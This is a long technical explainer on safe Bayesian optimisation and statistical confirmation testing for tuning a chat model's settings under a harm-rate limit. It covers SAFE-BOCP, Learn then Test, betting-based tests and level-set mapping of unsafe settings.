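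The team also has to know how often large errors occur. Zhang and colleagues estimate this from m samples of the noise and add a correction ψ, which is large enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−2mψ²). In the example, ψ has to be smaller than 0.21%, so 95% confidence requires about 340,000 samples. The team can easily simulate that many sets of prompt counts but can't run that many real harm tests.

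### How SAFE-BOCP performed

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on artificial functions of one input, averaging most results over 1,000 runs. In one version, the surrogate's length scale was three times too long, so the surrogate modeled harm as changing much more slowly than it actually did.

With 20 trials, an allowed violation rate of 10% and a correct surrogate, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best possible performance, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP. With the wrong length scale, SAFE-BOCP still kept violations within 10% and reached about 87.5%. SafeOpt performed better, but more than 10% of its trials were violations. In a test with 50 trials and an allowed rate of 30%, SAFE-BOCP reached 97.5% by trial 20. SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by trial 25, when more than 30% of its trials had been violations.

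With noisy measurements and the wrong length scale, SafeOpt met its guarantee of no violations only when the noise was high, because high noise widens its bounds and makes it more cautious. The same happened in a simulated chemical reactor, where the search adjusted temperature and acidity over 50 trials. The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level in both problems.

Zhang and colleagues also used real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The search recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a recommendation was a violation if the user had rated the film below 4 out of 5. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of violations within the allowed rate for several choices of that rate, while SafeOpt missed its target of zero violations.

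Without noise, the guarantee follows from arithmetic, so the violation rates in those tests mainly confirm that the software works. The tests are more informative about performance, which the limit on violations reduced only slightly. But the artificial problems allowed violation rates of 10–30%, so they provide little evidence about a short search with a 5% limit.

### Harm relative to an unseen baseline

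Some teams set the harm limit relative to their current practice instead of using a fixed value. Suppose a company can use only one filter threshold at a time across its whole service, and changes it once a day. It wants the harm rate to be at most 1 percentage point higher than the usual threshold would have produced that day. It can measure the harm rate at the new threshold, but not what the rate would have been at the usual one.

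A doctor can't give the same patient two treatments at once and see what each would have done alone. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (July 2026), Avery, da Silva and Jensen address cases like this by combining split conformal prediction with SAFE-BOCP. The chat team can avoid this problem with stored prompts by running the original model on the same prompts. On live traffic, it can often give a random half of users the original model for comparison.

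In the filter example, the company first collects data under its usual threshold. It trains a model on some of those days to predict harm from the day's traffic, and keeps another 99 days for calibration. Suppose the model overestimated harm by at most 0.8 points on the calibration days. If the model predicts 3.0% harm for a new day, the company takes 2.2% as a lower bound on the harm the usual threshold would have caused that day, with a 1% chance of error. It uses a lower bound because it must not overestimate that harm.

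Adding the 1-point tolerance gives a limit of 3.2% for that day. The trial counts as safe if harm at the new threshold is 2.9%, and as a suspected violation if it is 3.5%. That suspicion would be wrong if the true baseline was 3.1%, as it might have been, because the new threshold would then have added only 0.4 points. Returning to the usual threshold always counts as safe.

### When conditions have changed

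The calibration days have to be comparable with the days of the search. If the mix of days has changed, Avery and colleagues weight each calibration day by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Suppose 10% of calibration days had many new users, and 40% of days do now. Each such day gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each of the others gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The software calculates the bound from the weighted errors. If the calibration data came from a different method of choosing settings, they set the weights by comparing how likely each choice was under the baseline with how likely it was under that method.

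Reweighting can greatly increase the amount of data needed. The new day also has a weight, and the calculation treats its unknown error as infinite. With 100 calibration days, a new day with many new users has 4/104, or 3.8%, of the total weight. This exceeds the accepted 1%, so the bound is infinite and every new threshold counts as a suspected violation. A finite bound for such a day requires about 396 calibration days.

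The weights correct only for changes in the mix of days. If a new kind of attack makes the same traffic more harmful, the old errors no longer predict new ones. After a sudden change in the mix, Avery and colleagues pause the search and calculate new weights. For gradual changes, they give older data less weight and return to the baseline in every other trial to collect fresh calibration data.

In their artificial tests, violations stayed below the allowed rate when the weights were right. Ignoring a sudden change broke the guarantee, most severely when the change came early. Using the wrong weights did more harm the more the new conditions differed from the old ones. The company can't calculate this difference before the search, because it depends on outcomes nobody has observed yet.

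### The allowed rate after paying for the estimate

Some violations now escape notice because the lower bound is wrong. To leave room for them, Avery and colleagues run SAFE-BOCP with a stricter rate,

α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, α′ is 4.0%. If the new threshold must also be no worse than three other baselines, the constraint uses four estimates. Their error rates add up to 4%, so α′ falls to 1.0%.

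SAFE-BOCP then subtracts its own reserve. For 100 trials with η = 1 and Δ₁ = 0, the internal target is 2.1% with one estimate but −1.0% with four. With four estimates, the company would need more than 192 trials for a positive target. At the update rate of 0.2 that Avery and colleagues used in their experiments, it would need 149 trials even with one estimate.

Avery and colleagues ran their experiments with an allowed rate of 10%, ε = 1% and ten random seeds. In the chemical-reaction simulator, the search maximised yield, and the baseline chose random conditions within a fixed range. The simulator could calculate what the baseline would have produced, so the researchers could check which suspected violations were real. In the MovieLens experiment, the search was meant to recommend less popular films without lowering ratings too far below those for the baseline, which recommended one of the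 five most popular films. The five test users had rated all the baseline films, so their ratings showed what the baseline would have achieved.

In both experiments, suspected violations stayed below 10%, and only a few of them were real. A search that knew the baseline outcomes came closer to 10%, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a safety limit far exceeded it. Because the bound is cautious, the search wrongly suspects some good settings and loses trials at them. With a very small tolerance, the search often fell back to the baseline. A larger tolerance reduced these fallbacks and led to better results. In the artificial tests, a poor prediction model also caused more fallbacks but didn't break the guarantee.

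### One trial or the average of many?

Avery and colleagues state in their theorem that each trial is safe with a probability of at least 1 − α. But their proof relies on the SAFE-BOCP guarantee, which limits only the average violation rate over all T trials, not the risk of a particular trial. In the worst case described earlier, the first trial was certain to be a violation even though the final rate was 4%. The guarantee does mean that a trial picked at random from the whole search has at most a 5% chance of being a violation.

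Gui and colleagues make the same distinction for online conformal prediction. They note that with a constant update rate, the chance of a miss at each step keeps fluctuating, even if conditions never change.

The allowance for hidden violations also holds only on average. Every trial uses the same calibration days, so if those days were unusually easy to predict, the lower bound will fail too often throughout the search. The company can expect the true violation rate to average at most 5% over many such searches, but the rate in a single search can be higher.

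### Severe, hidden and late violations

Both methods count violations regardless of size. With 10,000 answers a day and a 5% limit, a day with a 5.1% harm rate has 10 harmful answers too many and a day with a 40% rate has 3,500 too many, but each counts as one violation. *VABO* (2021) lets users define a score that grows with the size of a violation, then limits the total score. This suits harm better when severity varies widely. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

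Both guarantees also depend on correct reports of violations. If the harm test fails to detect half of all violations, a search that keeps reported violations at 5% can have a true rate of 10%. False alarms make the search too cautious. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, randomly reversed some of the reports in an image classification task with a target of 10% misses. The bounds became too cautious because successes outnumbered misses, so the reversals created more false alarms than undetected misses. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that wrong labels can cause errors in either direction.

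Wang and colleagues suggest ignoring a report when the current bound already rules it out. In SAFE-BOCP, that would mean ignoring any violation reported at a starting setting. This is dangerous on live traffic, because the report may be the first sign that the starting setting is no longer safe. The team should therefore apply the same stopping rule as with SafeOpt.

Late reports cause a similar problem, because if results arrive ten trials late, the search can have ten more violations before it reacts to the first. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines whether feedback is still useful when it arrives. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) allows for feedback that arrives only some of the time. For SAFE-BOCP, the team can keep the guarantee by counting every pending trial as a violation and correcting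 Δ when the result arrives. In the 100-trial example, this allows only two pending trials at the start.

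## Confirming the chosen setting on new data

A search ends with a few settings that look safe and perform well. Their measured harm rates are a poor guide to harm in deployment, because the search picked these settings partly for their low measured rates. The team needs to test them separately on data that wasn't used to choose them.

### Why the lowest measured harm is too low

Suppose a team tests 24 settings on 50 prompts each, and all 24 have a true harm rate of 10%. Each setting has an 11% chance of giving two or fewer harmful answers, a measured rate of 4% or less. The chance that at least one of the 24 does so is 1 − 0.888²⁴, or 94%. The lowest measured rate averages 2.8%, so the team would usually report a safe setting even though none is safe. With 500 prompts per setting, the lowest rate still averages about 7.5%.

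The error doesn't come from a biased measurement. Let ĥ(x) be a measured rate that is right on average at every setting, x* the setting with the least true harm, and x̂ the setting with the lowest measurement. Then, on average over the test data,

E[ĥ(x̂)] ≤ h(x*) ≤ E[h(x̂)].

The left side holds because the lowest measurement can't be higher than the measurement at x*, whose average is h(x*). The right side holds because no setting has less harm than x*. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (Saito and Nomura, 2024) proves the same result for performance. The chosen setting therefore looks better than the best setting really is, but it is usually worse.

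When settings differ in their true rates, a low measurement partly reflects a lower true rate. If true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, a setting that measures 2% on 50 prompts has an expected true rate of about 7.3%. If it measures 2% on 500 prompts, the expected true rate is about 3.3%. A surrogate's predicted mean makes this kind of adjustment, but how well it does so depends on the surrogate's calibration.

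### How far selection has misled searches

Saito and Nomura tuned a policy, a rule that picks one of ten actions for each user, using only records from an older policy. They estimated a new policy's performance by weighting each recorded reward by how much more or less likely the new policy was than the old one to take the recorded action. This estimate is right on average for any policy fixed in advance. They then ran 1,000 trials with the tree-structured Parzen estimator and kept the policy with the best estimate on 1,000 validation records. They repeated each search with 25 random seeds on simulated data, where they could also calculate the true performance.

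With one older policy, the estimate rose a lot during the search, but true performance did not improve. With another, the search started from a very good policy and returned a significantly worse one. Random search did better in that case, although the Parzen estimator raised the estimate more. Saito and Nomura trace the problem to extreme overestimates, which the Parzen estimator sampled more often. Harm counts from a direct test can't be wrong by as much as these weighted estimates, so the problem should be milder for the chat team.

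*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed the records of many published searches. It defines overtuning as ending a search with a setting that does worse on new data than one that had led earlier in the same search. Excluding the 38.5% of searches that had almost nothing to gain over the first setting tried, about 60% had no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice did worse on new data than the first setting. Small datasets, a single validation split and, up to a point, more trials made overtuning more likely.

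Schneider and colleagues care less about the gap between the validation score and the score on new data, since a search uses its scores mainly to rank settings. The gap matters much more when there is a harm limit, because a search can rank every setting correctly and still accept an unsafe one if all the harm measurements are two points too low.

In the bachelor's thesis *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) ran 480 searches of 30 trials each on four very small language models, with 2 to 33 million parameters. The winning setting's validation accuracy was about 0.2 points too high on a task with 8,980 validation examples and almost 0.9 points too high on one with 1,257. Both gaps grew as the search went on, but they are small because the validation sets are large. The thesis measures accuracy and has no significance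 tests, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be on a harm rate measured on 50 or 200 prompts.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) repeatedly split one dataset, chose a classifier's setting on one part, and estimated its true risk on held-out data. They set a risk limit of 20% and accepted a 10% chance of exceeding it. When they picked the setting with the lowest measured risk, the estimated true risk exceeded the limit in more than 10% of the splits, while a rule based on statistical tests kept this to no more than 10%.

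### A test the search has not seen

The confirmation test has five steps:

1. Fix the finalists. Before drawing new prompts, the team writes down which saved models it will test, the harm limit, the confidence level, the number of prompts and the passing score.
2. Draw fresh prompts at random from the kinds of request that the system will receive. Rewordings of the search prompts are not fresh.
3. Use a different judge if possible, ideally people.
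4. Run the test once, and count an answer without a verdict as harmful until someone labels it.
5. Correct the confidence level for the number of finalists.

Retesting the chosen setting on new prompts removes the effect of luck in the original prompts, but not the effect of the judge's errors. If the search favoured a setting because the judge misses its harm, the same judge will pass it again, however many new prompts are used.

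Repeating a failed test until it passes reintroduces selection bias. A model exactly at the harm limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test at 95% confidence, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. The team should also score the finalists' quality on new questions, because the search selected them partly for their high quality scores.

Companies that test changes on live users face the same problem. In *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025) propose using an adaptive phase to find a promising version, then comparing it with the current one in a conventional randomised test. The company deploys the new version only if it beats the current one on every metric, such as revenue and safety. They argue that adaptive experiments find good versions quickly but do not estimate their effects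 accurately. Their adaptive phase therefore looks for the version most likely to pass the randomised test, which may differ from the one with the best average. For the chat team, a finalist at 2% harm with slightly lower quality may be a better choice than one at 4%, as the next calculation shows.

### How many clean outputs are enough

If a model's true harm rate is h, the chance that n independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − h)ⁿ. At any rate above the limit L, this chance is below (1 − L)ⁿ. To keep the risk of passing an unsafe model at or below δ, the team needs (1 − L)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

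n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − L).

For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the required number of clean outputs is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For a 1% limit, it is 299. Conversely, n clean outputs show with confidence 1 − δ that the rate is below 1 − δ^(1/n), which is close to 3/n at 95% confidence.

If five finalists all have harm rates exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes a 59-output test is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of finalists, which keeps the total chance of passing an unsafe one to at most δ. Dividing δ = 5% among five finalists gives each 1%, so each needs 90 clean outputs for a 5% limit or 459 for a 1% limit. The number needed per finalist grows slowly as finalists are added, but the total grows much faster. For a 5% limit, testing all 24 settings from the first example would take 121 outputs each,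 or 2,904 in total, compared with 450 for five finalists.

If the judge catches only 70% of harmful outputs, a 5% bound on flagged harm is a 5/0.7 = 7.1% bound on true harm. To show that true harm is below 5%, the team must show that flagged harm is below 3.5%, which takes 85 clean outputs for one finalist or 130 for each of five finalists. False alarms don't invalidate this bound, because they only make the test harder to pass. The 70% should be a cautious estimate of the judge's catch rate on the finalist's own outputs.

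A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. Allowing some harmful answers takes more prompts but gives a safe model a better chance. All the tests below show harm under 5% with 95% confidence for one finalist:

| Harmful answers allowed | Prompts | Chance of passing at 1% true harm | At 2% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% | 76% | 16% |
| 10 | 336 | over 99% | 92% | 21% |

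A model at 4% is safe but will probably fail any of these tests. The team has to choose a row before testing, because picking the most favourable one afterwards would amount to several attempts to pass.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general method for choosing among many settings. For each candidate xⱼ, the method starts with the hypothesis that xⱼ is unsafe, meaning h(xⱼ) > L. It then uses the test data to compute a p-value, the chance of seeing as few harmful answers as were observed, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly L. If the p-value is small enough, the method rejects the hypothesis and certifies the setting.

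The method controls the family-wise error rate, the probability that the list of certified settings contains any unsafe setting. Because this guarantee covers the whole list, the team may pick any setting on it without another correction, even if they compare quality on the same test data. If the list is empty, the method returns no setting.

The Bonferroni correction is one way to control this error, and fixed sequence testing is another. In fixed sequence testing, the team orders the candidates without looking at the test data, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. No further correction is necessary because the team can certify an unsafe setting only if the earliest unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

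Suppose the team tests five finalists on 200 prompts each, with a 5% limit and δ = 5%:

| Finalist, in order | Harmful answers | p-value | Bonferroni (needs 1%) | Fixed sequence (needs 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.04% | Certified | Certified |
| B | 3 | 0.9% | Certified | Certified |
| C | 4 | 2.6% | Not certified | Certified |
| D | 6 | 12% | Not certified | Not certified; stop |
| E | 3 | 0.9% | Certified | Not tested |

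The fixed sequence gains C and loses E. A poor order can leave good candidates uncertified, but it doesn't make the procedure unsafe. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe starting from several points in the order, with δ divided among them, and a more general scheme in which a setting's share of δ goes to its neighbours once it is certified.

### Pareto Testing and searches that aim for the test

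With many hyperparameters, a team needs a good way to choose which candidates to test and in what order. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that splits the data in two. An optimiser uses the first part to find the Pareto front, the candidates with the best available trade-offs. The method ranks these from most to least clearly safe by their p-values on the first part, then runs fixed sequence testing in that order on the second. The chat team can use its search records as the first part and the fresh prompts as the second.

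The method also handles several limits at once. A setting is unsafe if it breaks any of them, so its combined p-value is the largest of the separate ones. If a finalist has a p-value of 0.4% for harm in English and 3% for harm in Portuguese, the combined value is 3%, so the finalist passes at 5%, with no need to divide δ by the number of languages.

A full Pareto front includes many settings that will never pass the test and others that are needlessly cautious. A year later, *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, combined the test with Bayesian optimisation. The method uses the limit, the confidence level and the amount of data to work out which measured values are likely to pass, and directs the search to that part of the front. For example, with 1,000 test prompts, a 5% limit and 95% confidence,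 a single finalist passes with up to 38 harmful answers, so the search would concentrate on settings with a measured harm rate of around 3.8% or a little less. The final test still uses separate data, so a poor surrogate can make the search miss good candidates but can't weaken the guarantee.

*Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses a shortcut to choose two thresholds that determine when a reasoning model stops. It sets the first threshold to meet one risk limit, then holds it fixed and sets the second to meet the other. The paper reports that this works as well in practice as Learn then Test, with some loss of rigour. A team that wants the full guarantee should use fresh data for the second step, since the first threshold already depends on the data used to set it.

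### Testing while the results come in

With Learn then Test, the team must collect all its data before testing whether a model is safe. If it checks the p-value after every ten prompts and stops as soon as the result looks good, an unsafe model has many chances to pass. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an extension, Adaptive Learn then Test, that allows such checks by replacing p-values with e-values.

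An e-value works like the winnings of a gambler. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares it to a roulette wheel: if a player can make money on average, the wheel isn't fair. Here the team bets against the claim that the model is unsafe. It starts with one unit, and every output multiplies its wealth by

1 + b(L − y),

where y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and b is the size of the bet. With L = 5% and b = 0.5, a harmless output multiplies the wealth by 1.025 and a harmful one by 0.525. If the true rate is 5% or more, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore look after every output and certify the model as soon as its wealth reaches 20.

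Reaching a wealth of 20 takes 122 harmless outputs if none are harmful, plus about 26 more for each harmful one. With the largest possible bet, b = 1/(1 − L), 59 harmless outputs are enough, as in the zero-failure test, but a single harmful output reduces the wealth to zero. For five finalists, the wealth has to reach 100 instead of 20.

The adaptive method allocates more test outputs to promising candidates and can stop early. Farzaneh and Simeone report that it finds reliable settings with substantially fewer evaluations. It can also control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unsafe settings on the certified list. This is a weaker guarantee for a team that will deploy only one setting, because the setting it picks may be one of the unsafe ones.

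Farzaneh and Simeone also describe two extensions that fit harm tests well. R-AutoEval+ combines the betting approach with prediction-powered inference and adjusts how much it relies on the judge's labels as the data come in. A graph-based version of Pareto Testing uses existing knowledge of which settings are likely to be more reliable. Farzaneh and Simeone take the list of candidates as given, so any search, including Bayesian optimisation, can supply it.

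### A certified model is not a certified setting

The probability in these guarantees refers only to the test data. Angelopoulos and colleagues start from a trained model, and Farzaneh and Simeone limit their book to settings adjustable after training, such as a filter threshold or the temperature. In both cases, users get the system that was tested. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues extend the method to settings that require retraining, but their guarantee is also a probability over the test data.

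Harm varies between training runs at the same setting, so the test result applies only to the model tested, not to every model trained at that setting. Schneider and colleagues make the same distinction for performance, between the error of a model trained on one training set and the average error over possible training sets.

Choosing the best model widens the gap between its harm rate and the average for its setting. Suppose each of 24 settings produces models with an average harm rate of 5%, and the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the team trains once at each setting and measures harm perfectly, the best saved model has a true rate of about 1.1% on average. It will correctly pass a confirmation test against a 5% limit, but a new model trained with the same setting has about a 50% chance of exceeding that limit.

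The simplest solution is to deploy exactly the model that passed, with the same system prompt and filters, and to test every retrained model as a new finalist. This is enough if the team retrains rarely.

A team that wants to approve the setting itself has to retrain with new seeds and test each resulting model. The zero-failure formula applies again, with training runs in place of outputs. If three new runs are all safe, the share of unsafe runs could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Showing that this share is below 20% takes 14 new runs, all of them safe, and showing that it is below 10% takes 29. The run that led the team to choose the setting doesn't count, and these figures assume that the verdict on each run is correct.

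Fewer runs are enough if the team assumes that harm rates follow a normal distribution across seeds. Suppose five new runs have rates of 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.7% and 4.1%. Their mean is 3.4% and their standard deviation 0.52 points, so the 95% upper limit for a sixth run is

3.4 + 2.13 × 0.52 × √(1 + 1/5) = 4.6%.

The factor 2.13 comes from the t distribution and allows for having only five runs. The result depends heavily on the assumption of normality. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, there is still a 59% chance that all five runs go well.

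### Repeating the search

Chance also affects the search through its initial settings, training seeds and prompts. To learn whether the method is reliable, the team has to repeat the whole search with new seeds and run a confirmation test on each winning setting.

Random search is the natural comparison, and a stronger one than it may seem, since thirty random settings have a 96% chance of including at least one from the best 10% of the space. The evidence is mixed on which method suffers more from selection. Schneider and colleagues found that overtuning was slightly more frequent but milder with two Bayesian optimisers than with random search. One optimiser chose settings that did significantly better on new data than those from random search, while the other's advantage was within the margin of error. In Agbaria's thesis, overtuning was larger with the Parzen estimator in later trials.

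A comparison of Bayesian search with random search should give both the same total budget. If the Bayesian search trained 26 models and ran 20 extra harm tests, each using a fifth as much of the budget as a training run, random search should get 30 training runs. The team should also compare the two winning settings on new prompts, because the best result measured during each search overstates how well its setting performs, and the size of that error can differ between the methods.

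If the two methods were equally good, Bayesian optimisation would win all five paired repeats 3% of the time by chance, and at least four of them 19% of the time, so four wins would be weak evidence. Five repeats of a 30-run search need 150 training runs for each method, which is more compute than many teams have. A team that has already trained a full grid of settings can replay both methods on the stored results with little extra compute, but the replay includes new training seeds only if the grid does.

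If two runs of the search choose different settings and both settings pass with similar quality, there are probably several good settings, and the team can take the one with less harm. If several runs find no setting that passes, a single success is weak evidence that the method is reliable, although the model it produced can still be safe.

If models retrained with the same setting have different harm rates, the team should first check whether the prompts alone could explain the difference. Suppose three retrained models give 4, 11 and 24 harmful answers on 400 prompts each, or 1%, 2.75% and 6%. Sampling noise would produce a spread this wide less than once in 1,000 times, so the training runs really differ. Their average of 3.25% is below the limit, but that doesn't make the setting safe, because the third model is probably unsafe.

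Two tests of the same saved model can also give different results. If the model gives no harmful answers on 59 prompts and then three on another 59, the team can't keep the first result and discard the second. The combined result is three harmful answers in 118, which has a p-value of 15%, so it doesn't show that the rate is below 5%. If the team had planned a betting test from the start, with b = 0.5, the test's wealth would now be 2.5, and the team could keep testing. It could certify the model after another 85 harmless answers in a row.

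## Mapping and reporting the unsafe settings

Suppose the chat team's chosen setting, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 64, has passed its confirmation test. A new engineer later doubles the learning rate so that the model learns more from the same data. The test covered only one model, so she can't tell from it whether 2 × 10⁻⁵ is safe. She needs a map of the safe and unsafe settings, and a search can find a good setting without producing one.

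### Why a successful search leaves danger unmapped

An optimiser spends most of its trials where it expects good results. *Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys* (2026) warns that a short-sighted search can settle around the workable settings it already knows and leave large parts of the space unexplored. Some searches stay near known settings on purpose. In *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (2026), the software stays close to the best configuration found so far because it is tuning a live network, where a bad configuration would break service commitments. SafeOpt tries only settings it can reach from its starting point. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, add that the search may never leave its starting region if the start is badly placed and the parameters are cautious.

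A typical summary also lists the five best settings and leaves out the runs that diverged or exceeded the harm limit, although the violations are the only direct evidence of where the unsafe settings begin.

This matters more because the best solutions under a constraint tend to lie on its boundary, where the risk of failure is highest, according to *A BRAVE Alloy Design Campaign (Bayesian Risk-aware Alloy discoVery and Exploration)* (2026). In the alloys it studies, vanadium adds strength but also promotes an unwanted crystal phase, so the strongest alloys are closest to failing. If a higher learning rate raises both quality and harm, the chat team's search will raise the rate until it reaches the harm limit, and even a small increase later can then cross that limit.

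### Safe, unsafe or undetermined

Level-set estimation is the task of finding where an unknown function is above or below a threshold, using as few measurements as possible. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, applied it to chlorophyll in Lake Zurich, where high levels indicate an algal bloom and every measurement uses up a boat's time and battery. They fit a Gaussian process and class each location by its confidence interval. For harm, with predicted rate μ, standard deviation σ and β standard deviations on each side, the rule is:

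- safe if μ + βσ ≤ L
- unsafe if μ − βσ > L
- undetermined otherwise.

At a limit of 5%, a setting with an interval of 1–4% is safe, one with 7–15% is unsafe, and one with 3–8% is undetermined. *Adaptive Defective Area Identification in Material Surface* (2023), which maps flaws in materials, calls the undetermined class necessary to account properly for uncertainty. Without it, the software has to classify every setting as safe or unsafe, even those far from any that have been tested.

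The usual choice is β = 1.96, which leaves at most a 2.5% chance that a given safe label is wrong, if the surrogate is right. That is a statement about one setting, and a map has many. The guarantee that Gotovos and colleagues prove covers all settings and rounds together, so it needs a β of

√(2 ln(Nπ²t²/(6δ))),

where N is the number of settings, t the number of trials so far and δ the accepted chance of error. For 120 settings, 30 trials and δ = 5%, β is 5.5. A setting with a predicted harm of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points is clearly safe at β = 1.96, but at 5.5 its interval reaches 5.2% and it becomes undetermined. Gotovos and colleagues found their own formula too cautious and used 3 in their experiments. The proof also assumes that the true function comes from a known Gaussian process, which no team can check for harm.

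Two details of their algorithm need changing for harm. It tolerates errors up to a margin ε, so with ε = 0.5 points it could class a setting with 5.4% harm as safe. The team can avoid this by mapping against 4.5% instead of 5%. The algorithm may then call some settings between 4% and 4.5% unsafe, but every setting it calls safe will be within the real limit. The algorithm also never revises a label. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, tested another method with this property and found that it sometimes produced a worse map because it couldn't correct early mistakes. The chat team should relabel the whole map after every trial.

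As in the surrogate, a diverged run doesn't count as a violation. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that software learns the wrong boundary if it treats a missing measurement as a bad design. The map should label the diverged setting "training failed" and leave its harm undetermined unless results from neighbouring settings determine it.

### Measuring where the answer is in doubt

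Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (2005), introduced the straddle rule for choosing the next trial. It measures the setting with the highest score

1.96σ − |μ − L|.

Suppose setting A has a predicted harm of 4.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and setting B has 10% with a standard deviation of 3. A scores 1.96 − 0.5 = 1.46 and B scores 5.88 − 5 = 0.88, so the team measures A next. If the team chose by uncertainty alone, it would measure B, which is probably unsafe anyway.

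The score is the distance from the limit to the nearer end of the confidence interval. The limit is 1.46 points inside A's interval of 2.5–6.5%, so A's score is 1.46. A negative score means the whole interval is on one side of the limit, so that setting already has a label on the map.

Bryan and colleagues counted how many trials each rule needed to put 99% of test points on the correct side of a threshold, or 95% for the function with four inputs:

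| Rule | Wavy function, two inputs | Function with jumps, two inputs | Wavy function, four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Highest uncertainty | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Chance of a wrong label × uncertainty | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Picking the settings with the highest chance of a wrong label, without regard to uncertainty, did much worse. On both two-input functions it failed to reach 99% within 10,000 trials, because once it found a point near the boundary it kept measuring there. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes the same problem. The straddle rule mostly avoids it because σ falls with each measurement, but the rule measures too often at the edges of the searched ranges, because uncertainty is highest there.

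The advantage over plain uncertainty sampling may shrink when measurements are noisy. Gotovos and colleagues also found uncertainty sampling clearly worse on their two datasets, but no rule beat it by much in the noisy tests of Ishibashi and colleagues. In the table, even the best rule needed more than 100 trials to map a function with two inputs and a winding boundary. Harm probably has a simpler boundary in learning rate and batch size, but a team with 30 runs should still expect a wide undetermined band.

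A team with several machines can choose several trials at once. Gotovos and colleagues propose that the software pick one setting, reduce σ as if the result were already in, leave μ unchanged, and then pick the next. Simply taking the settings with the highest scores would be wasteful, because they tend to be next to each other. With batches of 30, the proposed method was only slightly less accurate than waiting for each result before choosing the next setting.

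### When to stop mapping

The obvious rule is to stop once every setting has been classified as above or below the threshold, but in experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, searches using this rule often ran out of budget first. Some settings have true values so close to the threshold that, with noisy measurements, no practical number of trials can show which side they are on.

They therefore accept a margin around the limit. For each setting, the software calculates the probabilities that harm is above the limit, that it is below the limit, and that it is outside the margin. The smallest of the three probabilities measures the remaining doubt about that setting. This value eventually becomes low for a setting well inside the margin, even though nobody knows which side of the limit it is on. The search measures the setting with the highest value and stops when the values for all settings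 add up to less than 1%. If the surrogate is right, the whole map is then correct to within the margin with at least 99% probability.

The margin can be wide. They suggest setting it from the measurement noise and the number of measurements to allow for a hard setting, which they put at five. For 120 settings, a noise of 1 percentage point and a prior standard deviation of 3 points, their formula gives a margin of 1.7 points on either side. Every setting between about 3.3% and 6.7% could then be too close to call. Halving the noise would roughly halve the margin, but takes about four times as many prompts per test.

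Their method gives each setting the most probable of the three labels, which is sensible only once little doubt remains. A team that runs out of budget before then should not use those labels. For example, with a predicted harm of 4.5%, a standard deviation of 3 points and a margin of 1 point, a setting has a 57% chance of being below the limit and a 26% chance of being within the margin. The method would label it as below the limit despite the 43% chance that it isn't. The interval rule correctly leaves it undetermined.

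### How much of the budget to spend on the map

The search's trials, including the violations, already contribute to the map. But finding the boundary requires different trials from improving quality. Wang and Li say that level-set methods can be too aggressive in locating safe regions and so hold back the optimisation.

*Truncated Variance Reduction*, by Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), handles both aims with one algorithm. It keeps a list of settings that still matter, which are those that could be the best when optimising and those not yet classified as safe or unsafe when mapping. It then picks the trials that most reduce the remaining uncertainty about those settings, and can account for trials that differ in cost or noise. A simpler plan is to work in stages. The chat team could use 30 training runs to find a good setting, then 16 chosen by the straddle rule to map the unsafe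 settings, and keep 14 for the audit described below.

If the budget allows only a few mapping runs, they should test settings near the chosen one, because later changes will usually be small. Someone is far more likely to halve the batch size or raise the learning rate by a quarter than to multiply the learning rate by eight.

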